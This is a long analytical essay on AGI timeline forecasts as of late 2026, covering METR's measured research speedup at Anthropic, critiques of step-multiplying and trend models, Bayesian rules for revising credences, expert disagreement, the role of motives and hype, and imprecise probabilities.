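The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond any human, by the end of that year. Lifland says in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the authors wanted to follow AI's development all the way through because nobody else had done so plausibly. The scenario was faster than the authors' median forecasts but close to what most of them considered the single most likely timing.

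*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. The scenario placed its 2027 events 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

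The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the best score on a leading programming test was well behind. Critics have pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the speedup of AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted. One author replied that AI companies' revenue has since grown past the prediction. That's fair, but revenue doesn't measure how fast AI improves itself, which the scenario depends on.

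The grading also revealed that the group had published a graph of predicted time horizons with the wrong curve. Real horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph but 104% of the pace the model implied, so anyone using the graph to check the forecast would have concluded that AI was a third behind schedule when it was slightly ahead.

The forecasts for an automated coder moved quite far in eight months:

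| Median date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2025, Lifland's median for a slightly more demanding milestone had been 2030. He therefore moved his forecast about two years later and then back by two years.

### The update of November 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and fall of 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval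 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reached that figure on 10 November. It found that Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. In August, he had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, every author thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is AGI by most definitions.

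Their simple extrapolations of different measures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only those runs of their existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, and half of these reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and a measurement then suggests that the event has happened, either could be wrong. Take someone who accepted the 4%. They think METR would arrive at a figure like this with 60% probability if the true speedup was that large, and with 15% probability if it was smaller. Their credence in the large speedup should rise only to 14%. To reach even odds, they would have to put the chance of a misleading figure at no more than 2.5%, which is hard to justify when METR itself would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3. So it makes more sense to accept the 1.7 if one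 already doubted the model. But then February 2027, which comes from the runs that the same model considered least likely, deserves little weight. (The authors do spend part of their update looking for what the model got wrong, without reaching a firm conclusion.)

The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but they aren't independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check the step from 1.9 to 1.7, which attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. If AI accounts for 40% of the acceleration instead, its effect is a factor of 1.36. Applying the 80% to the estimate for all developers gives a factor of 1.32.

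### Whether AI is making researchers ten times faster

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's findings would mean for individual researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speedup.

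Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed similar reasoning, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that, on these assumptions, making a team seven times as fast is worth as much as giving it 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of an older model. By that answer, a team of 100 with the newest model is as good as a team of 167 with the older one, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 (the square root of 1.67). That would raise overall progress by only 10–12%.

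Asking people what they would give up seems better than asking for a multiple, because a person who has just finished a week's work in a day may answer "five times" without thinking about the rest of the month. The comparison is imperfect, since the OpenAI question was about an older AI model rather than no AI. Lifland and colleagues had already acknowledged that self-reports may be too optimistic. The self-reports affect how much of the measured 1.9 to credit to AI, but not the measurement itself.

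Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in computing power for experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

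His strongest objection applies even if METR is right about everything. People who expect AGI to take decades often say that AI will automate AI research and then get stuck on work where data is scarce and results are hard to check. METR's findings concern Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, so they can't show whether that is true. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI would quickly follow a superhuman AI researcher should still think so after reading METR.

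Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He thinks the evidence supports earlier dates, but that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move a date dramatically. The same caution applies to slowdowns. *METR Time Horizons*, written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a newer kind of training took up a large share of the computing budget and could no longer grow faster than the rest of it.

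### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, started from everything that has to go right. (Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both authors thought AGI likely in the long run.) They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones succeed, and multiplied:

| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
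| People invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
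| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Some of this pessimism comes from the definition. "Transformative" AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. LEAP's definition doesn't require robots and allows five times the cost of a human. Dropping only the requirements for robots and mass-produced chips would raise the product to 1.4%.

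The lowest number, 16%, is based on a comparison between the computation AGI will need and what the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they are only 80% sure that AGI will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. They think current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and will improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Much of their final answer therefore depends on a quantity for which their own 80% range spans a factor of 100 million.

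Multiplying is correct if each number really is the chance of that step given all the earlier ones, but people find such chances hard to imagine. If ten steps each look 60% likely and are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.6%. Now suppose AI research in general has a 50% chance of going well, which would give each step an independent 90% chance, and a 50% chance of going badly, which would give each an independent 30% chance. Every step still looks 60% likely on its own, but the chance of all ten is now 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 17%.

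Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that they conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster than ours does, but also faces more regulation and a higher risk of war. They are pessimistic, though, about AI speeding up hardware progress. If they are wrong about that, success at the first two steps should raise the probability of the third well above 16%.

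Caution can also compound into a large error, even if no single estimate looks unreasonable. If ten steps each have a 95% chance and a cautious forecaster lowers each to 80%, the probability that all ten happen falls from 60% to 11%.

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can also leave out routes to AGI that skip one of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this by choosing steps general enough to fit any kind of AGI, but their second step, fast learning, doesn't seem strictly necessary. A company could train an AI slowly and then copy it a million times, which it can't do with a human lawyer. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI could do without fast learning should raise that factor from 40% to 70%. This raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.7%, but similar doubts about several steps would compound. Even a 10% chance that the whole framework is flawed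 would raise the total above 2%, if transformative AGI had a 20% chance in that case.

Trend models have the opposite fault. A forecast of AGI in 2027 also depends on many conditions: the measured speedup is real, the threshold is low enough, success in research carries over to other work, and nobody intervenes. The AI Futures Project assumes there will be no intervention. That is a legitimate assumption, but anyone who quotes the project's dates as forecasts of what will actually happen ignores the chance that someone will intervene.

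### Less than one in a thousand

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) gave AGI well under a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Bouchard argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, which current AI can't do. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top level of the video game StarCraft II. Even a person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster.

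Bouchard gives five reasons why larger models and more data won't make up for this. First, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that repeating the scale-up of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that companies have already done would take five times the world's annual electricity. Second, AI can't learn from video in the way it learns from text. Third, hardly any recordings exist of many skills, such as psychotherapy. Fourth, real jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt from a few examples. Fifth, language models generalize so weakly that their trillions of words of output contained no correct and novel idea in any academic field.

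The fifth reason no longer holds, because in 2026 AI helped to solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics. The other four are more serious, particularly the lack of data for jobs that nobody records. But they are mostly reasons why scaling up *existing* methods won't produce AGI, and the forecast covers every method. Bouchard accepts that new ideas could solve these problems and says of the research on video that "we have no idea when it will be solved". That uncertainty is a good reason not to predict 2029, but it can't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. If the yearly chance is constant, 0.1% over seven years implies an average wait of about 7,000 years.

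A credence that starts so low can also stay low after strong evidence. If the mathematical results of 2026 were 30 times as likely given AGI by 2032 as without it, a credence of 0.1% should rise to only about 3%.

### Whether shifting forecasts are irrational

Forecasters who follow Bayes' rule revise their forecasts in response to evidence, so frequent revisions are not in themselves a sign that forecasters don't know what they are doing, though critics sometimes treat them as one. But before the evidence arrives, the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. The person discussed earlier, with a 20% credence in AGI by the end of 2029, would go to 43% if a system passed Hassabis's Einstein test and to 11% if none did. They gave a pass a 28% chance, so their expected credence after learning the result was 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, or about 20%. If they expected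 their credence to be higher next year on average, they should raise it today.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that the total movement in a rational credence must also equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty. Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in the credence p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Someone whose credence swings widely should therefore, on average, end up less uncertain. In the Einstein test, the expected squared change is 0.28 × 0.229² + 0.72 × 0.089², or about 0.020, which matches the average fall in uncertainty from 0.160 to 0.140.

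Suppose a forecaster's credence that a system will meet LEAP's definition by the end of 2030 is 30%, 50%, 25%, 55% and 35% at five successive reviews. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0625, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to about 0.23. Over the same reviews, uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. Even learning the final answer would have removed only 0.21, so the forecaster has already moved more than they should have expected to over the whole life of the question, without getting closer to an answer.

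One such path proves little, even though it looks like overreaction to news, because the rule is about averages and evidence can point one way and then the other by chance. Under this rule, the forecasts of up to a quarter of rational people who start at 30% can move four times as much as expected. Showing overreaction requires many forecasters or many claims, ideally claims that don't all depend on the same news.

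The AI Futures forecasts are even harder to test, because the group mostly publishes median dates and the milestones it forecasts have changed. A median can drift predictably even when every credence is rational. A person who gives 60% to AGI in 2028 and 40% to 2050 has a median of 2028, and if they can learn which is right only by waiting, that median can only stay the same or move later. Kokotajlo's medians for an automated coder moved earlier twice in 2026, which is weak evidence of a predictable drift, and Lifland's had moved later before that. Mowshowitz suspects that many people who revised their dates in November were catching up with evidence they had ignored for months, which would make their earlier forecasts the irrational ones.

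The same rules are also demanding for people whose credences are very low. Someone at 0.4%, the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached, must be at least 96% sure that no later evidence or argument will ever bring them up to 10%, because a chance above 4% of reaching 10% would put their expected future credence above 0.4%. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their result surprised them and that they had held a much higher estimate until recently. Building one model had just changed their estimate that much, so they had little reason to be so sure that another model wouldn't raise it again.

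## What disagreement and motives say about the evidence

Most people base their views about AGI on what informed people tell them, not on a forecasting model of their own. In late 2026, informed opinions range from "already here" to "perhaps never". How much these opinions count as evidence depends on how many are independent, and on whether the people who hold them would have said the same thing even if the evidence were different.

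### The spread of opinion in late 2026

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it is more competent than any human expert, will happen before 2029. Kokotajlo puts this chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil says "10-20%" over three years. The explosion would come from a loop in which AI improves AI research, which then produces better AI, while the supply of chips and data stays roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this loop would run for long.

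Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, is closer to Kokotajlo. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and international security, is at the other extreme. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he calls the chances of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 "approximately zero".

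| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | AGI, undefined | Already here |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
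| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2047 if it happens |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens |
| Lindsay | One system better than humans in all cognitive areas | "Approximately zero" for 2027, 2030 or 2041 |
| Denning | Human-level intelligence | Perhaps never |

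Different definitions explain some of this spread. Mowshowitz lists six events that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, from a system with a particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. But Kokotajlo and Lindsay are both talking about AI that outperforms people in all areas, so they disagree about more than definitions.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The table shows the range of opinion but not how many people hold each view. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gives some idea. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

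That question was about one method, not about when AGI will arrive or whether another method could produce it. Someone who gives current approaches a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040, and new ideas a 25% chance of doing so if current approaches fail, would answer "unlikely" but should put the overall chance of AGI by 2040 at 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The report that accompanied the survey, AAAI (2025), is fairly hopeful about human-level robots, and its chapter on AI with bodies finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to them so far.

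As in the LEAP question about "rapid" progress, the 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. It would have been 100% if they had all given scaling a 30% chance and called that unlikely.

The Decoder reports that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents came from academia and 53% from North America. Respondents could choose which of the 17 topics in Smith's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) to answer questions about, and only 31% chose embodied AI. The 76% figure may therefore describe a self-selected part of the sample. The answers also date from before March 2025, so they don't reflect what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

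### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. David Christensen gave the standard example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident in their answers, because at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has any reason, apart from their own calculation, to think the other made it.

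Adam Elga defended a more exact rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before you hear your friend's answer, you can estimate your chance of being right if the two of you disagreed. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. If your friend is a peer, you should think the two of you equally likely to be right. Christensen's and Elga's views are known as conciliatory.

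Thomas Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the original evidence still counts after peers discover they disagree. If the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and a peer has misread it as supporting 60%, the person who read it correctly shouldn't have to move all the way to 40%. Kelly also objects that always splitting the difference makes it too easy to become rational. Two people who had both misread the same evidence, and held credences of 70% and 90%, would become rational just by moving to 80%.

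Kelly's objection seems right, but his view is hard to apply, because a person who has misread the evidence can feel just as sure as one who hasn't. The friends in the restaurant can settle their disagreement with a calculator. Christensen also allows you to dismiss your friend's answer if it is $450, more than the whole bill. Lindsay probably thinks he can dismiss Kokotajlo's forecast in the same way, and Kokotajlo may think the same of Lindsay's, but they have nothing like the bill to check the forecasts against.

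Elga noticed that his rule gives little guidance in disputes like this. To judge whether somebody is your peer on abortion, you have to set aside their views on abortion and on everything connected with it, which leaves little evidence. Lindsay and Kokotajlo also disagree about what intelligence is and whether trends in test scores mean much, so neither has neutral grounds for judging whether the other is a peer. Kokotajlo and Erdil have much more in common, so a compromise between them makes more sense.

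### Averaging two credences

Suppose Kokotajlo's "over 50%" is 60%. A reader who trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and knows nothing else, could average Kokotajlo's 60% and Erdil's 20% to get 40%. The reader could instead multiply their odds and take the square root. Kokotajlo's odds are 1.5 to 1 and Erdil's are 0.25 to 1, so the combined odds are √(1.5 × 0.25), or about 0.61 to 1, a probability of 38%.

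The choice of method matters more when one of the credences is extreme. If Lindsay's "approximately zero" means 0.01%, averaging it with 60% gives 30% by the first method and 1.2% by the second. The first method is better for a reader who thinks that one of the two has the right picture but can't tell which. With the second, anybody could largely determine the result by giving a small enough number.

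Both methods give the wrong answer if the two people have different evidence. If Erdil and Kokotajlo both started at 10% and each then learned something the other didn't know, Erdil's odds must have risen by a factor of 2.25 to reach 20%, and Kokotajlo's by a factor of 13.5 to reach 60%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who has both should multiply the starting odds by both factors and end up at 77%, which is higher than either estimate. In reality, they rely on much of the same public evidence, so an average is closer to the right answer.

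A reader who knows Kokotajlo's and Erdil's reasons can do better than averaging their forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects much faster progress afterward. Erdil mainly doubts how far the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would go. Someone who gives full automation before 2029 a 70% chance, and gives the loop a 40% chance of then leading to an explosion in time, should put the chance of both at 28%. If they later learn something about whether research can speed up without more chips, they can revise the 40%.

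### Many voices, few sources

In November 2026, several well-known people moved their forecasts earlier within two weeks. Five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward and named METR's report as the biggest single influence. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He also cited METR, and thanked Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with the essay. Much of what these forecasters said depended on the same measurement at one company, so their forecasts were not fully independent evidence.

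Statisticians have a formula for how much a group like this is worth. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than 1.7. The additional readers of METR's report still help a little, because each of them might have noticed a mistake in it.

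Critics of AGI repeat each other too. In October 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published Heaven's essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. Guillaud (2025) retold it for French readers in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, and HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quoted it. These three count as roughly one source. Similarly, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* cites Landgrebe and Smith among those who think current methods can't produce AGI, but that citation is not further evidence for anyone who has already weighed their argument.

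### Who counts as an expert

People who are good at forecasting, building AI or studying minds are rarely good at all three. Lindsay argues that AGI forecasts rest on misunderstandings about intelligence, information and organization, which philosophers and social scientists have studied for decades or even millennia. That is a good reason to consult them, but if they still haven't settled these questions, their expertise is a better reason for uncertainty than for a probability near zero. Lindsay also concedes that a short essay can't do justice to any of these issues.

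According to AAAI, the field's early failures made AI researchers wary of speculating about its future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the discussion. Skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. The introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, credits Ramez Naam with predicting the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. That record is a reason to read his skeptical argument about self-improving AI carefully. But solar panels got cheaper along a fairly steady trend, while the dispute about AI is over whether a trend will suddenly speed up.

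It makes sense to ask each group about the part it knows. AI researchers can say what the next systems will probably be able to do, and people who study minds and workplaces can say how closely test scores relate to performance in real jobs. Forecasters are practiced at turning such judgments into probabilities.

Superforecasters were more skeptical about AI than experts in 2022, but the two groups have since moved closer together. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. Agreement between groups with different skills is better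 evidence than agreement within one group, although superforecasters and experts have presumably been reading the same news.

### Money, hype and religious hope

Some critics think that belief in AGI has little to do with evidence. In *Deep Hype*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital sustains the belief, because investors need stories about enormous future returns and companies supply them. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now. Promoters can also redefine a vague goal after a failure more easily than a precise one such as making insulin. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion with the stated aim of funding AGI research. Hanna and Bender point out that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that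 could generate $100 billion in profit.

Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that predicted dates often follow funding cycles, but supports this with a selection of public statements, which can't establish it. A proper test would compare executives' predictions before and after they raise money with predictions made at the same times by people who have nothing to sell. Company leaders do tend to give earlier dates than outside panels, but self-selection could explain this even if every executive were sincere, as it could explain the early dates that AGI researchers give.

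Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Guillaud says such theories combine a story flexible enough to survive disappointment, the promise of a better future for believers who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of being saved from the horrors of this world. The philosopher Shannon Vallor tells Heaven that people said the same sort of thing about computers and the internet, but that those existed and AGI doesn't. Lindsay likens talk of a godlike machine that will either save or destroy humanity to religious prophecy.

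The comparison fits some people better than others. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their group's predictions for 2025, they reported that progress had been slower than predicted, which conspiracy theorists don't usually do. Hope of salvation also can't explain why Christiano and Kokotajlo believe in something they expect to be very dangerous. Critics can answer that fear helps sell AI too. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* maintains that the people most vocal about the dangers have sped the industry up as much as anyone, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the story of AI destroying humanity to the industry itself. AAAI reasonably questions whether companies benefit from telling people that their product will end humanity. If hope and fear both count as signs of a motive, critics can explain any belief in AGI this way, whether or not it is true.

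### What a motivated statement is worth

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that AI companies push the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. It says the fundamental question is "who benefits from making us believe" that AGI is coming, rather than whether it is (quoted in Slashdot, *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). This is a reasonable question about power, but the answer doesn't tell us whether AGI is coming. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, but the drug may still work. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

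A better version of the criticism doesn't commit the fallacy. If people would say that AGI is near whether or not it was, then their saying so is weak evidence that it is. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that they would say it if it were true divided by the chance that they would say it if it were false. Suppose a listener starts with a 20% credence that AGI is near:

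| What the listener hears | Chance of this if AGI is near | Chance of this if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who is raising money says AGI is near | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A researcher with nothing to gain says AGI is near | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| The executive declines to say AGI is near | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |

The executive's announcement provides almost no evidence, but it doesn't lower the credence. Someone who already ignored such announcements has no reason to become more skeptical after learning that the speaker wanted money. Statements against the speaker's interests can be strong evidence, as in the last row. Erdil's 20% is a mild example, because he works at a company whose chief executive, Hassabis, expects AGI in two to three years.

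Motives can also distort evidence other than testimony, since a company can publish its best results and withhold the rest. This works better with some kinds of results than others. Anthropic had much to gain from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer would have rejected a wrong proof no matter who wanted it to be right.

### The motives of deniers

Deniers have motives too. If academics have learned to avoid speculation about the future, some of them would be cautious about AGI whatever the evidence. AAAI also notes that the leading models are too expensive for universities to develop. If scaling up those models were enough to produce AGI, academics would have less to contribute, which is uncomfortable for the two-thirds of the survey's respondents who work in academia. People who write skeptical books and blogs have an incentive to stay skeptical to keep their readers.

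The same calculation applies to academics. Suppose an academic would call scaling inadequate with 85% probability if it is inadequate and with 60% probability if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so a listener who starts out 50% confident that scaling is inadequate should move only to 59% after hearing the academic say so. An academic who disagreed with most colleagues and said that scaling would work should have a larger effect, lowering the listener's confidence from 50% to 27%.

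Some critics also face hostility for their views. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, reports growing online attacks on Emily Bender, Iris van Rooij and others. This makes it harder to explain their position by self-interest, though they also receive praise from people who agree with them. If we allow fairly for motives on both sides, most of what's left is their arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who makes them.

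### Whether belief can bring AGI about

A forecast can come true partly because people act on it. The standard example is Moore's law, the 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which chip makers later used as a target. Belief in AGI similarly attracts money for chips and researchers. Belsunces Gonçalves, a critic of hype, also thinks that shared visions of a technology help bring it into existence.

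Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 with ordinary spending and a 30% chance with heavy spending. Suppose also that investors will spend heavily only if they think the chance is at least 20%. If everyone believes 10%, spending stays ordinary and 10% is correct. If everyone believes 30%, they spend heavily and 30% is correct. We can't decide which to believe by studying AI systems alone. We also have to know what investors are doing, and they are spending heavily. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in American data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029. In this example, a person who knew about that spending should believe 30%.

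They should not raise their credence again on the grounds that investors must know something. The investors may only have read the same forecasts, in which case the forecasts would count twice. Money also can't make an infeasible thing feasible. Patrons paid alchemists to turn base metals into gold, and the alchemists failed because no chemical process can do it.

People who believe a forecast may also act to prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and then governments to reach an international agreement, because they think AI able to replace human researchers could arrive in 2027. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If people take these warnings seriously enough to stop, AGI probably won't arrive in 2027. The forecasts assume no such slowdown, so if one happened,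 AGI's failure to arrive on time wouldn't count for or against them.

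## One probability or a range

Someone who has compared the forecasting models and listened to both Kokotajlo and Erdil may still be unable to settle on a probability of AGI. 40% may seem no better than 25% or 55%, and thinking harder may not help. Some philosophers say that such a person should hold a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Others say that a perfectly rational person always has one number, however arbitrary it feels.

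Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends single numbers but starts with an example that seems to count against them. A stranger on the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next thing will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics about such bags, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. We know much more about AI than about the bag, but much of the evidence conflicts.

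### The case for a range

Suppose you have tossed one coin thousands of times and about half the tosses came up heads. Another coin is bent, and you have never seen anyone toss it. You might give heads a 50% chance on both coins, but you have far more evidence about the first. The philosopher James Joyce calls this a difference in the weight of the evidence, which he distinguishes from its balance, or how far it favors one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains Joyce's view that you should give heads a probability of exactly 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second.

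A person who gives a range might only mean that they haven't worked out their number, just as someone might say that a table is between 1.9 and 2.1 meters long. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) argues that a person can also know their own opinion clearly and still have no single number. More self-knowledge or computing power would not give them one. Levi thinks even superhumans should sometimes be in this state, because any exact figure would go beyond their evidence.

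Levi's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than black, and the second only if black is more probable than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. For Levi, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Either choice is then permissible in each case, and a person may reasonably pick the bet with known odds both times. (There are less flattering explanations. People may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.)

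Ranges can also come from exact probabilities. Suppose AGI needs two more breakthroughs, each with a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and we don't know how they are related. The chance of both could be as low as 20%, if one tends to fail when the other succeeds, or as high as 60%, if they always succeed together. To get a single figure, we have to make an assumption about how they are related. If we assume they are independent, for example, the chance of both is 36%.

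A person with an imprecise credence about when AGI will arrive has a range of probabilities for each date. Someone can be unsure of the date and still give each date a single probability, as the LEAP experts do in their forecasts.

### Whether ignorance is a probability at all

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance can't be a probability. Suppose you are waiting for a coded message, and the number 6 means "sea" in one code book and "not sea" in another. If you know nothing about the truth of the message, learning that the sender used the other book shouldn't change your confidence in it. You must therefore be equally confident in "sea" and "not sea". Norton extends this argument to every claim that logic alone doesn't settle, and concludes that a completely ignorant person gives them all the same value.

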